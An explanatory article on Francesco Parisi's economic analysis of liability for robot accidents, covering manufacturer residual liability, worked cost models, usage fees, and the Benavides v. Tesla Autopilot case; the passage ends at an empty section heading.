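# Francesco Parisi on the law and economics of liability for robots

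## Francesco Parisi, the economics of accidents and the problem of robots

Francesco Parisi is a scholar of law and economics who, with Alice Guerra and Daniel Pi, has studied who should pay when a robot's decision injures somebody. They propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which careless operators and careless victims bear the losses they cause and the manufacturer pays for every other accident, whether or not the robot was defective.

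Economists usually explain accident law as a system of threats, because a driver who expects to pay for running somebody over will drive more carefully. A robot has no money or liberty to lose, so the law has to threaten people who can make the robot safer, use it less or keep out of its way, and those are usually different people.

### A lawyer who learned economics

Parisi holds chairs in law at the University of Minnesota and in public economics at the University of Bologna. He has a law degree from Rome (1985), a doctorate in law from Berkeley (1990) and a doctorate in economics from George Mason University (1998). His Rome thesis was about contracts that people conclude by computer, and it became a book, *Il contratto concluso mediante computer*, in 1987.

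Parisi came to economics by chance, according to Parisi's 2019 lecture accepting a lifetime achievement award from the European Association of Law and Economics. In the final year at Berkeley, while writing a dissertation on the history of negligence, Parisi walked into the wrong classroom fifteen minutes late. The instructor was writing equations about tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. The equations came from Steven Shavell's 1980 model of accidents, and Parisi's robot papers still build on that model.

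Torts have remained one of Parisi's main subjects since. His CV runs from a 1990 book on negligence and judicial discretion, through articles on causation and the sharing of losses, to experiments with Guerra on how people take care. It also lists Guerra, now an economist at Bologna, and Pi, now a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, among former students he advised or whose dissertation committees he sat on.

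### Care, activity and the loss that is nobody's fault

Suppose that slowing down near a crossing costs a driver $3 of time per trip. It also reduces the expected loss from hitting a pedestrian, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, from $10 to $4. Slowing down is worth it because it lowers the total cost of the trip from $10 to $7.

The driver's care level is how carefully the driver makes each trip, and the activity level is how many trips the driver makes. The pedestrian takes care by looking before crossing, and the pedestrian's activity level is the number of walks along that road.

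Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If courts require drivers to slow down here, the driver does so at a cost of $3 a trip and owes nothing if an accident still happens. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm whether or not he was careless. He still slows down, because his total expected cost is $7 if he does and $10 if he doesn't. Both rules therefore lead him to take the same care.

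Negligence and strict liability differ in how many trips drivers take. Suppose a trip is worth $5 to the driver but its full cost is $7, so it would be better if he stayed home. Under negligence he goes, because he bears only $3 of the cost and the pedestrian bears the other $4. Under strict liability he bears the whole $7 and stays home.

That $4 is the residual loss, and residual liability is the duty to bear it when everyone has taken the care the law requires. Shavell's theorem concerns which party has this duty. A court can find out whether a driver braked, but it can hardly decide how many trips in a year are too many. The legal standard of care therefore leaves out the activity level and any other precaution a judge cannot check. Only the party who bears the residual loss has a reason to take such precautions.

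The algebra is short. In the second of the robot papers, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, give the conventional formula for the total cost of accidents and care:

wzp(x, y)L + wx + zy

Here w is the driver's activity level and x the driver's care, z and y are the pedestrian's activity level and care, p is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. One more unit of driving costs society x + zpL, but a careful driver under negligence bears only x. If the law moves the residual loss to the driver, the driver takes zpL into account, but a fully compensated pedestrian then ignores wpL. A defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a careless victim, makes the pedestrian take care but doesn't affect how often the pedestrian walks there. No payment from one party to the other can make both bear the full loss.

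Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accidents, proposed in 1965 that a faultless injurer and an innocent victim might share the loss. Parisi recalled in the award lecture that Calabresi remarked in 1996 that scholars and courts had failed to take the idea seriously for thirty years. Part of its appeal was fairness, which most economic models of law leave out of their objective.

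Parisi took up the idea, first with Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Bruno Lovat in 2014 and then with Emanuela Carbonara and Guerra in a 2016 article, *Sharing Residual Liability*. The 2016 article revisits Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it at least expense, and considers dividing the residual loss instead. In the example above, a driver who bears half of the leftover $4 faces $5 a trip, so trips worth between $3 and $5 disappear while those worth between $5 and $7 go on. The pedestrian bears the other half and so has some reason to walk elsewhere. Each party has an incentive to reduce the risk, though it is too weak. Economists call an outcome second-best when it is the best one available but leaves at least one party's incentives wrong.

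For robots, the three authors assigned the entire residual loss to the manufacturer, a party absent from the driver-and-pedestrian model.

### What a robot changes

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, begin by distinguishing robots from tools. A tool extends what its user can do but leaves the decisions to the user, while a robot takes over some of them. The paper deals with harm caused by the robot's decisions, such as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. It excludes cases such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian because its brakes failed, since the same thing would have happened with a human at the wheel.

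Negligence does not apply to a robot because, as Guerra and colleagues say in the second paper, a robot executes an algorithm rather than exercising care. How often the algorithm goes wrong depends on its quality, which depends on how much the manufacturer spent on research. In the older model, the driver could lower the risk on every trip. With a robot, the manufacturer, whom the older model does not include, fixes much of the risk before the machine leaves the factory.

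The authors doubt that human operators would catch a robot's errors. The better robots become, the harder it is for people to follow how they reach a decision, and an operator who overrides a machine that is usually right will often make things worse. The authors also worry about liability rules that would discourage people from using robots. They expect machine error to do society far less harm than human negligence does, so much less that speeding up the change to robots would by itself drastically cut accident losses. They offer no figures for this, and the difference surely varies by machine and task.

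They are most concerned with the gap left by what they call design limitations, where a robot behaves badly in a situation its makers did not foresee. Their example is a self-driving car whose software could not take into account that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. In their view, products liability (a producer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product) would not cover such a case, because failing to provide for every special circumstance is not a design flaw. Ordinary products liability can, however, deal with malfunctions, where the robot cannot carry out its algorithm's decision or a bug produces behaviour that nobody intended.

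Yet the manufacturer could often reduce design limitations. For example, it could build cars that learn where the slippery stretch is and pass the information to other cars. If the manufacturer is never liable for accidents on that road, it has less reason to pay for the research. Shavell's theorem applies to research as it does to mileage. A court would find it very hard to say how much research was enough, so the incentive has to come from bearing the loss.

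The size of the gap depends on what courts will accept as a defect. The authors cite litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without the driver doing anything as a guide to how a court might infer a defect in a self-driving car. If judges were willing to infer defects from bad outcomes, existing law would cover many design limitations and the gap would shrink, but manufacturers and victims would still have to argue over the meaning of "defect" in every case.

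### Who paid in 2021

*Liability for robots I* also surveys how the law treated robot accidents at the time, mostly in the United States. Aviation has the longest record, since the first autopilot, a gyroscopic wing leveller, dates from 1909. When an autopilot causes an accident, the airline pays and the manufacturer generally does not. The paper attributes the early results to manufacturers writing careful disclaimers and warnings, fighting claims aggressively and rarely settling, which built up precedents in their favour.

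Products liability law has changed a great deal since those cases, but the airlines still pay, though for different reasons. A claimant must show that the risk was reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult once the Federal Aviation Administration has approved the system. Pilots also have a duty to watch the autopilot and override it if it becomes unsafe.

That duty is a poor model for other robots if they are as opaque as the authors say, because a duty to override helps only where the human can tell that the machine is wrong. A pilot has instruments that show the aircraft losing height, but a doctor looking at a treatment plan from a diagnostic program may have nothing comparable.

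Legislators had mostly dealt with whether self-driving cars may use public roads, and few had addressed who pays after a crash. Tennessee's statute provides that liability "shall be determined in accordance with product liability law, common law", or other applicable law. This refers the question back to existing law, which can support holding either the manufacturer or the driver liable. One can argue that driving software is part of the car, so the manufacturer is responsible for its errors. One can also argue that driving has been gradually automated since the electric starter, that neither cruise control nor anti-lock brakes ever excused a driver, and that whoever switches the system on remains responsible. In an ordinary crash where the driver took due care and the car had no defect, the victim bears the loss, and a court may well see a crash caused by a design limitation the same way.

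Surgical robots had already led to lawsuits, usually over errors by their operators. Fully autonomous medical robots were still uncommon, and the authors found no clear rule for them. Industrial robots fall under separate rules, because a worker injured by one usually claims workers' compensation and cannot sue the employer in tort.

Some of the law has since changed, including the European Union's rules on defective products. But *The Economics of Evolutionary Programming*, a paper by Luppi and Parisi listed for the Italian Society of Law and Economics' 2025 conference, still describes it as increasingly difficult to attribute a robot accident to a particular party. One new reason they give is that some programs keep changing after release, through random variations that the manufacturer tests and then keeps or discards. They name Tesla and Volkswagen as companies that improve driving software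 in this way. A victim would have to connect the injury to one variation among many, when users, other software and road conditions may also have contributed. Because the developer usually has sole access to the records, Luppi and Parisi would require developers to keep intelligible ones.

### How the papers came about

Guerra and Pi wrote about robots before Parisi joined them. In April 2015, their *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2015) adapted the standard model of accidents that only one side can prevent. They concluded that while a technology is still spreading, a negligence standard tailored to it gives people the right incentives to take care, and that no improvement on the standard model is possible for activity levels. The paper is probably the early draft that the 2021 acknowledgements mention as "Tort Law for Robot Actors".

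By 2021 the proposal had changed. In *Liability for Robots*, a conference abstract that lists no co-author, Parisi combined negligence for operators and victims with strict liability for manufacturers, and called this "manufacturer residual liability". The two joint articles, the first on the law and the second with the economic model, appeared online that November and in print in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* in 2022. Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024), with Levi Seidel as a fourth author, brought the two together in *Robotic Torts*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction.

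The paper on evolutionary programming has since added a complication. Luppi and Parisi consider a manufacturer that tests n variations of a working program in real use. They write the value of the tests to society as

E(n) = pⁿR(n) − n(1 − p)γH − C(n)

where p is the probability that a variation improves on the current program, R the long-run reward from an improvement, γ the probability that an inferior variation does harm, H the harm, and C the cost of testing. The term pⁿ shrinks as n grows, so the reward becomes less likely with each further variation. The manufacturer's own calculation has the same form, except that it counts only a share δ of the reward, the part it can capture, and a share α of the harm, the part for which it is liable.

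If the manufacturer keeps the whole reward and pays for all of the harm, its calculation is the same as society's, and it stops testing where society would want it to. If it keeps the whole reward but pays for none of the harm, it tests too much. It does not test at all if it pays for all of the harm and keeps none of the reward. Luppi and Parisi argue that this last case is a real danger because patent law protects small and rapid changes to a program poorly. Where patent law fails to protect these changes, limiting the manufacturer's liability may be the second-best policy.

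This partly conflicts with a rule under which the manufacturer pays for every accident that is nobody's fault. If an improvement reduces accidents, the manufacturer keeps the gain even without a patent, because it has fewer accidents to pay for. But if a variation makes a robot faster, cheaper or more useful, competitors can copy it, while the manufacturer alone pays for the experiments that went wrong.

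## Who pays under the proposed rule, and how it rewards care and safety research

Under manufacturer residual liability, a court first decides whether the operator and the victim each took the care the law requires, and those findings determine who bears the loss.

| | Victim careful | Victim careless |
|---|---|---|
| Operator careful | Manufacturer | Victim |
| Operator careless | Operator | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

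Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and does $10,000 of harm. If the company running it ignored the robot's alerts, the company pays. If only the cyclist was careless, the cyclist bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, and the cyclist does not have to show that anything was wrong with the robot.

When the operator and the cyclist were both careless, the result depends on which negligence rule a legal system combines with the manufacturer's liability. Under simple negligence, the court considers only the operator's carelessness, so the operator pays the full $10,000. Under contributory negligence, the cyclist gets nothing. Under comparative negligence, the two divide the loss by their degree of fault, so an operator that was 60% at fault pays $6,000. The manufacturer pays nothing in any of these cases, and the three rules give the same result in every other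 kind of accident.

### Which accidents the rule covers

Guerra and colleagues designed the rule for harm from a robot's own decisions when a human operator keeps some control, even if only a little. Some operators can direct and override the robot, while others only service it, read its warnings and keep it out of dangerous conditions. Even operators with this limited role can be careless, for example by using a medical robot on the wrong patient, taking a vessel out in unsafe weather, altering the software or skipping maintenance.

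The victim must be someone other than the operator, because an operator injured by the robot has an ordinary products liability claim. The authors also treat the manufacturer as a single party, and they leave open how firms should divide the liability when one writes the software and another builds the machine.

Some robots have no operator. If the maker of a driverless taxi also runs the fleet, nobody else controls the car, so the manufacturer is strictly liable, with a defence if the victim was careless. If everyone on the road travelled in such cars, victims could not be careless either, and only strict liability would remain. A separate taxi company that serviced the cars would presumably still count as an operator, since maintenance alone is enough.

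In 2005 the economists Hay and Spier described a different rule with a similar name, "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the manufacturer pays whatever damages a user who caused harm cannot afford. Under the robot rule, the manufacturer owes nothing for a careless operator's accident, even if the operator is bankrupt. Guerra and colleagues say that their rule's efficiency does not depend on the operator's wealth, because the rule concerns harm that careful operators cause. But operators are careful because they fear having to pay, so an operator with no money has less reason to be careful.

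### The model and a worked example

The authors add the manufacturer to the driver-and-pedestrian formula. The total cost of accidents and precautions becomes

(wz/r)p(x, y)L + wx + zy + r

As before, w and x are activity and care, but now they are the operator's. The victim's activity and care are still z and y, p is still the probability of an accident, and L is still the loss. The new symbol, r, is what the manufacturer spends on the robot, including safety research. The first term is the expected accident loss, and the others are the costs of the operator's care, the victim's care and the manufacturer's research.

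Because the expected loss is divided by r, doubling the spending halves it. Guerra and colleagues chose this form because it is easy to work with, and they say that their qualitative results also hold for more general forms. The manufacturer pays for research once, however much people use the robot, whereas the operator must take care on every trip. Research also substitutes for human care, because care prevents less harm when the robot is already safe.

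One more dollar of research reduces the expected loss by (wz/r²)pL. It is worth spending as long as it saves more than a dollar, so the efficient amount satisfies

(wz/r²)pL = 1

A careful operator pays only for care, while a careless operator also pays the whole expected loss if the victim was careful. A careful victim is always compensated, by the operator if the operator was careless and by the manufacturer otherwise. A careless victim of a careful operator gets no compensation. If the operator and the victim each expect the other to be careful, neither gains by being careless.

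Operators and victims have good reason to expect each other to take care. Under contributory negligence, for instance, a careless victim bears the loss whatever the operator does, so the victim takes care. The operator therefore can't count on the victim's carelessness to escape liability, and takes care too. The same reasoning applies under simple negligence, but it starts with the operator.

When both are careful, the manufacturer pays for every accident. Its costs are r + (wz/r)pL, and it minimizes them by spending on research until the last dollar saves a dollar of losses, which is the efficient amount. In the model, the threat of having to pay keeps both careful, so nobody ever pays for carelessness.

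As an invented example, suppose the operator makes w = 100 trips, z = 1, and the victim's care is fixed. Suppose also that pL = 17.93e^(−5x) and due care is x = 0.3, so pL = 4. The expected loss is then 400/r. The efficient r is 20, where the marginal reduction in expected loss, 400/20² = 1, equals the cost of another unit of research. The expected loss is then 20, and research and accidents together cost 40.

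A manufacturer that never pays for accidents has no reason to spend 20. If it spends only 5, perhaps the minimum needed to produce a robot it can sell, the expected loss is 80 and the total is 85. The manufacturer saves 15, but the victims' expected loss rises by 60.

Due care costs the operator 100 × 0.3 = 30. An operator who cuts care to 0.1 spends only 10 on it, but pL rises to about 10.9 and the operator now has to pay the expected loss of about 54, for a total of about 64.

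Due care depends on how much the manufacturer spends on safety research. The standard of 0.3 is right if the manufacturer spent 20, but if it had spent 5, the right standard would be about 0.58. A court that cannot tell how safe a robot is will therefore have trouble deciding how closely its operator should watch it. The rule limits the damage if the court sets the wrong standard. If the court required care of only 0.1, the manufacturer would face larger losses and raise its research spending to about 33. The total cost, including the operator's care, would rise from 70 to about 76.

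Parisi and his coauthors call the outcome second-best because the rule gives neither person a direct reason to limit their activity. They expect usage fees to reduce this problem.

### Should manufacturers have a standard of care too?

The law could instead make the manufacturer pay only if it did too little research. Guerra and colleagues reject this because courts cannot judge how much research is enough. In the example, a judge would have to know how quickly accidents fall as spending rises to know that 20 was the right amount. Under residual liability, only the manufacturer needs to know this. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) see a similar difficulty, since a negligence standard would have to set a minimum level of autonomy for the machine, which is hard to put into words and might affect innovation.

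Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a discussion draft about self-driving cars, is more hopeful about negligence. He models an algorithm that works flawlessly in the situations its design covers and erratically in all others, where covering more situations costs more. He agrees that asking whether an algorithm took due care while driving is "virtually incoherent", and would have courts examine the design. He finds that ordinary negligence, applied to the design and combined with a duty of care for humans, can give everyone efficient incentives. He thinks most states' existing products liability rules already fit an efficient regime, although some states would probably need substantial reforms.

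Talley finds that strict liability with a defence of contributory or comparative negligence can do the same, and this is close to what Guerra and colleagues propose. But he worries that it would discourage adoption. Human drivers under a negligence rule leave the residual loss with the victim, so too few people will switch to self-driving cars if switching means taking on that loss. Guerra and colleagues reply only that their rule is simpler and more practicable.

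Which side is right about negligence depends on what a court can check after an accident. Talley cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It had one lidar sensor, while Uber's earlier test cars had seven, and this limited its vertical field of view. A court can count sensors and ask the company to explain the difference, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the company should have spent another year preparing the software for slippery roads. Negligence looks workable for choices like the number of sensors, but the argument Parisi and his coauthors make for residual liability is strong where the missing precaution is research that nobody did.

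### Who has the evidence

After an ordinary accident, the victim has to prove that the injurer was negligent to get compensation, and so has a strong reason to look for evidence. Under the proposed rule, a careful victim receives compensation whether or not the operator was negligent, and so has less reason to investigate. Guerra and colleagues expect the manufacturer to investigate instead, because it doesn't have to pay if it can prove the operator was careless. It can collect evidence with black boxes or dash-cams in cars and decision logs in surgical robots. They conclude that careless operators would be more likely to pay than they are now.

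One objection is that the manufacturer controls the records and gains whenever a court blames the user, even wrongly. It has a financial reason to produce a log showing that the operator ignored an alert, but none to produce a log showing that the alert came too late.

Suppose that in the worked example the manufacturer persuaded courts to blame operators for half of the accidents that were nobody's fault. It would then spend about 14 on research, and the total cost of research and accidents would rise only slightly, from 40 to about 42. But careful operators would pay about 14 for accidents they did nothing to cause. They would also have less reason to be careful, since care would no longer reliably protect them from liability.

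### Benavides v. Tesla

A case in Miami is relevant to both points, although the court applied existing products liability law. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

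In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the damages was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending that summer, according to *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the case.

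Under manufacturer residual liability, McGee would bear the whole loss because he was careless. Under existing law, Judge Bloom ruled that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn of Autopilot's risks. She also held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

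The plaintiffs argued that Tesla was negligent in allowing Autopilot to operate on a road it was not designed for. A defect claim like this might still be available alongside the proposed rule, since Guerra and colleagues accept that ordinary products liability could deal with malfunctions. Without such claims, manufacturers would have less incentive to guard against driver distraction. If a manufacturer pays nothing when a distracted driver has an accident, it saves nothing by making distraction less likely or by blocking the system on unsuitable roads. The problem does not arise in the model because everyone in it is careful, but real drivers get distracted, for example when they drop their phones.

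The dispute over the crash data supports part of what the authors predict about evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working with their lawyers found it in a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

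Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. He told the jury that the snapshot helped Tesla because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs used the same data to show that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and still planned a path through the spot where the couple stood. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

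Tesla therefore had the kind of recording that Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to make, and considered it favourable, yet the victims needed a hacker to get it. This single case may be unusual, but it suggests that the proposed rule would need to require developers to hand over their records, in addition to keeping intelligible ones as Luppi and Parisi propose. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

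### When liability makes operators pay attention

Obidzinski and Oytana study an AI system that handles a share π of situations alone and needs its user for the rest. In one version of their model, users choose how much attention m to pay, at a mental cost c(m), and bear a share α of the expected harm H(m). They increase their attention until

−(1 − π)αH′(m) = c′(m)

The left side is the liability a user avoids by being slightly more attentive, and the right side is the burden of that extra attention. Users who bear more of the harm are more attentive. But a more autonomous system requires its user's help less often, so 1 − π is smaller and the same increase in liability raises attention less. For example, a driver whose car needs help on one trip in a thousand gains little by watching the road on the other 999.

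These users at least know that their attention is limited. In the main version of the model, some users are naive and do not foresee the harm their inattention can do, so the threat of liability cannot lead them to guard against it. Obidzinski and Oytana find that making the manufacturer more liable can then lead it to invest more in autonomy, but may also lead it to charge more than naive users will pay.

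In their model the user always bears the same share of a loss. Under the robot rule the operator bears the whole loss if careless and none of it otherwise. This gives operators a strong incentive to be careful if courts can find out whether they were watching. If courts cannot, they treat an inattentive operator as careful, and the operator pays nothing. In the formula α is then zero, so watching saves the operator no money.

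De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, consider a professional, such as a doctor, who gets a recommendation from an AI system and can check it at a cost. If customers could observe how accurate the system was, making the professional liable would give everyone the right incentives. If customers cannot observe this, a developer that doesn't have to pay for harm has no reason to improve accuracy. In that case, making the professional liable is worthwhile only if it leads them to check the recommendation.

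That happens in a middle range of reliability, because professionals ignore a very unreliable system and follow a very reliable one without checking it. With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values, their formulas imply that a liable professional checks when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. If the developer is liable instead, the same professional never checks.

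They also examine a rule much like that of Guerra and colleagues, under which the professional is liable unless he or she checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule leads to too much checking, because checking now also frees the professional from liability. If courts can verify that a check took place but not what it revealed, then with the same values professionals check systems up to about 95% reliable. They also follow a favourable recommendation even after discovering that it is a hallucination, which can be right only by chance. Above that level of reliability, they stop checking and accept the liability, so the developer pays nothing and does not invest.

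Guerra and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the law always requires the efficient amount of care. For a very reliable robot, that may mean no checking, so an operator who skipped a pointless check would not be careless. Courts would have to relax the standard as robots improved. If they kept requiring checks that operators no longer made, operators would pay for every accident and the manufacturer would lose its reason to do safety research.

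## How prices pass the cost to robot users, and where this can fail

Under manufacturer residual liability, operators and victims who take care have no reason to limit a risky activity, so both do too much of it. Guerra and colleagues prove this for their own rule.

Their remedy is for the manufacturer to charge operators for use. They call this passing on of liability costs through prices "percolation". A self-driving car can record its mileage and a surgical robot can count its operations, so the manufacturer could charge by the mile or by the operation. The fee would equal the expected liability that one more unit of use creates:

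τ = (z/r)pL

An operator who pays a charge of τ per trip on top of the cost of care, x, stops when another trip is worth less than x + τ, which is the trip's full cost to society.

### The fee in the worked example

The worked example has so far assumed 100 trips. Suppose instead that the operator chooses how many trips to make, and that w trips are worth 1.5w − 0.005w². The first trip is worth about 1.5, and each further trip is worth 0.01 less than the one before.

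Care costs the operator 0.3 a trip, so without a fee the operator keeps making trips until one more is worth only 0.3, at 120 trips. With research spending of 20, each trip also adds 4/20 = 0.2 to the expected accident loss. A fee of 0.2 a trip makes the operator stop at 100 trips.

| | No fee | Fee of 0.2 a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 120 | 100 |
| Benefit to the operator | 108 | 100 |
| Cost of care | 36 | 30 |
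| Research | 21.9 | 20 |
| Expected accident loss | 21.9 | 20 |
| Net social benefit | 28.2 | 30 |

The last 20 trips bring the operator 8 in benefits, but they cost 6 in care and almost 4 in research and accidents.

The manufacturer could instead raise the price of the robot. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why buyers would prefer a fee per use. Once a buyer has paid a higher purchase price, another mile costs nothing more, so the buyer drives too much and the manufacturer has to set the price high enough to cover the extra driving. In the worked example, a manufacturer that recovered all its costs through the purchase price would have to charge about 43.8, leaving the operator with 28.2. If it charged 20 for the robot and 0.2 a trip, the operator would keep 30. Competing manufacturers should therefore offer the fee,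 as long as metering costs less than the 1.8 it saves.

A flat fee affects only how much people use a robot, but Shavell points out that the risk per mile also depends on where and when they travel and on the weather. To discourage trips on icy roads, the manufacturer would have to charge more for them, and so would have to know where each car was.

The fee is also part of Guerra and colleagues' case for putting the residual loss on the manufacturer. If operators bore the loss, they would limit their use, but they would have to induce manufacturers to do more research. They could in principle do this by paying for safety upgrades or demanding insurance against poor quality. Guerra and colleagues think this would work less well than the fee, because the quality of an algorithm is much harder to measure than mileage.

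### Cheaper robots and old robots

Careful operators aren't liable for a robot's accidents, so they have no reason to pay more for a safer one. They also usually can't tell how safe a robot is when they buy it. Guerra and colleagues argue that the market will still favour safe robots, because the manufacturer of a dangerous one expects to pay more in damages and has to charge more.

In the worked example, every robot makes 100 trips at the same level of care. A robot with research spending of 10 causes expected losses of 40, so its total cost to the manufacturer is 50. The total is 40 with research spending of 20, and 50 with spending of 40. If prices cover total costs, the robot with the efficient research spending of 20 is the cheapest, and buyers can find it by comparing prices alone.

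This depends on manufacturers expecting to still be in business when the claims arrive. A firm with few assets could spend 5 on research, sell the cheapest and most dangerous robots on the market, and go bankrupt after the first serious accidents.

Guerra and colleagues expect the heaviest users to buy new, safer robots first. Operators of a safer robot need to take less care on each trip, so the saving grows with the number of trips. In the example, raising research from 20 to 40 reduces efficient care from 0.3 to about 0.16 a trip. An operator who makes 100 trips saves about 14 in care, while one who makes 10 saves about 1.4 and may keep the old robot.

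The manufacturer remains liable for an old robot, so it has a reason to improve or replace it. It could offer free software and hardware updates, set an expiry date, or lease its robots and replace them at renewal. But expiry dates and leases also let a manufacturer sell the same customer a new machine sooner than safety requires, and customers would find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or sales.

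None of this helps if the manufacturer has gone out of business. In that case, the authors suggest, courts could treat the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself. Since an operator may not know that a robot is obsolete, they also suggest periodic inspections by inspectors who could withdraw a dangerous robot's certification. These measures would take old robots out of use, but would not compensate anyone whom such a robot had already injured while its operator was being careful.

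### Who pays for the research?

The argument about prices assumes perfect competition, in which the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. But research is a fixed cost, so supplying one more robot doesn't add to it. In the worked example, usage fees bring in 20, which covers the expected accidents. If competition pushed the purchase price down to the cost of building another robot, no revenue would be left to cover the 20 spent on research.

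Guerra and colleagues' formula for the competitive price does not solve this problem. They set the price equal to marginal cost, which they write as wzpL/r². But earlier in their model, that expression measures how much one more dollar of research reduces accident losses. The marginal cost of a robot would normally be the cost of building it plus the expected cost of its accidents.

Reading it as a price anyway gives odd results. The formula equals 1 for every robot at the efficient level of research and keeps falling as research rises past that level. The robot with research of 40 would therefore sell for 0.25, although it costs 50 in total.

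The authors also say that total costs, r + (wz/r)pL, will determine the price, and if so, their claim about cheap and safe robots holds. New firms might enter the market until prices only just covered total costs. But a firm with many customers can spread its research costs over more robots and undercut a smaller rival, so the market may end up with only a few manufacturers. Shavell's model of self-driving cars avoids this difficulty because safety is part of the cost of building each car, which a competitive price covers.

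In *Car accidents in the age of robots*, De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) assume that a single firm sells self-driving cars. They say that a manufacturer will invest in quality only if it has some market power. Guerra and colleagues leave imperfect markets to future work.

The harm from market power depends on how the manufacturer can charge. In the worked example, a monopolist could set the efficient fee of 0.2 per trip and take its profit through the purchase price, which could be as high as 50. The operator would still make 100 trips. If the monopolist could charge only by the trip, its most profitable fee would be about 0.75. Use would then fall to about 45 trips, research to about 13 and net social benefit to about 17, well below the 28.2 achieved with no fee.

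Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, study a monopolist more fully. Their robot operates by itself in some conditions and needs a human driver in others, and research increases the share of conditions, a, that it can handle alone. The monopolist charges

P = aC + (1 − a)(1 − F)/f

where C is its expected cost of maintenance and liability when the robot operates by itself. The second term is the mark-up. F is the share of potential users who value driving the robot less than the last buyer does, and f is the density of users at that buyer's valuation.

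Langlais and Li compare strict liability and negligence for a monopolist manufacturer and for users, which gives four combinations. Under all four, both sides take the right precautions once people have bought the robots. But the manufacturer generally sells too many or too few robots and does too much or too little research. They find that strict liability on both sides leads to the right amount of research if a regulator sets the number of robots and the manufacturer charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay.

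They also find that the monopolist sells more robots and does more research if it is liable only for negligent maintenance. In the published version, Langlais and Li (2025) conclude that the ranking of the combinations depends on market size, but that extensive use of strict liability "never dominates".

Neither version models manufacturer residual liability, so these results don't test it directly. The closest combination is negligence for users with strict liability for the manufacturer. In both versions, courts can also check whether the manufacturer did enough maintenance, whereas Guerra and colleagues think courts cannot check whether it did enough research. The point about prices still applies, since a manufacturer with market power may charge buyers much more than its expected liability.

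### What else ends up in the price

The fee τ covers only the expected accident loss, but a manufacturer would also have to pay for insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses makes people pay for insurance twice. Many accident victims already have health insurance, and if the manufacturer's liability insurance covers the same injuries, the public also pays for it through higher prices. People could be worse off even if strict liability made products safer, because the added insurance might cost more than the added safety is worth.

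Geistfeld is the Reporter for an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, so the argument may influence American law. The argument concerns strict liability for businesses in general, while under the proposed rule the manufacturer is not liable when somebody was careless. But the careful victims whom the manufacturer does compensate may well have their own insurance.

How much this insurance cost matters depends on how much the rule improves safety. In the worked example, the rule saves 45 in research and accident costs compared with never holding the manufacturer liable. The remaining accident losses are 20, so the extra insurance would have to cost more than twice those losses to cancel the gain. If research could hardly make a robot safer, even a modest insurance bill could exceed the benefit.

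Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at how people insure themselves. Health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so someone who uses a risky product pays no more for cover. Logue would have manufacturers and the businesses that deploy AI systems pay for all the physical injuries those systems cause. This supports percolation, because a usage fee can make users pay for a risk that their insurance premiums do not reflect.

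The same fee may discourage people from switching to robots, which was Talley's worry about strict liability. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, when human drivers are liable only for negligence, fewer people switch to self-driving cars if the manufacturer is strictly liable than if it is also liable only for negligence.

That is a problem for Guerra and colleagues, who want the law to encourage the switch to robots and would leave ordinary drivers under existing law. De Chiara and colleagues would remove the difference by making human drivers strictly liable as well.

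### Victims who pay no fee

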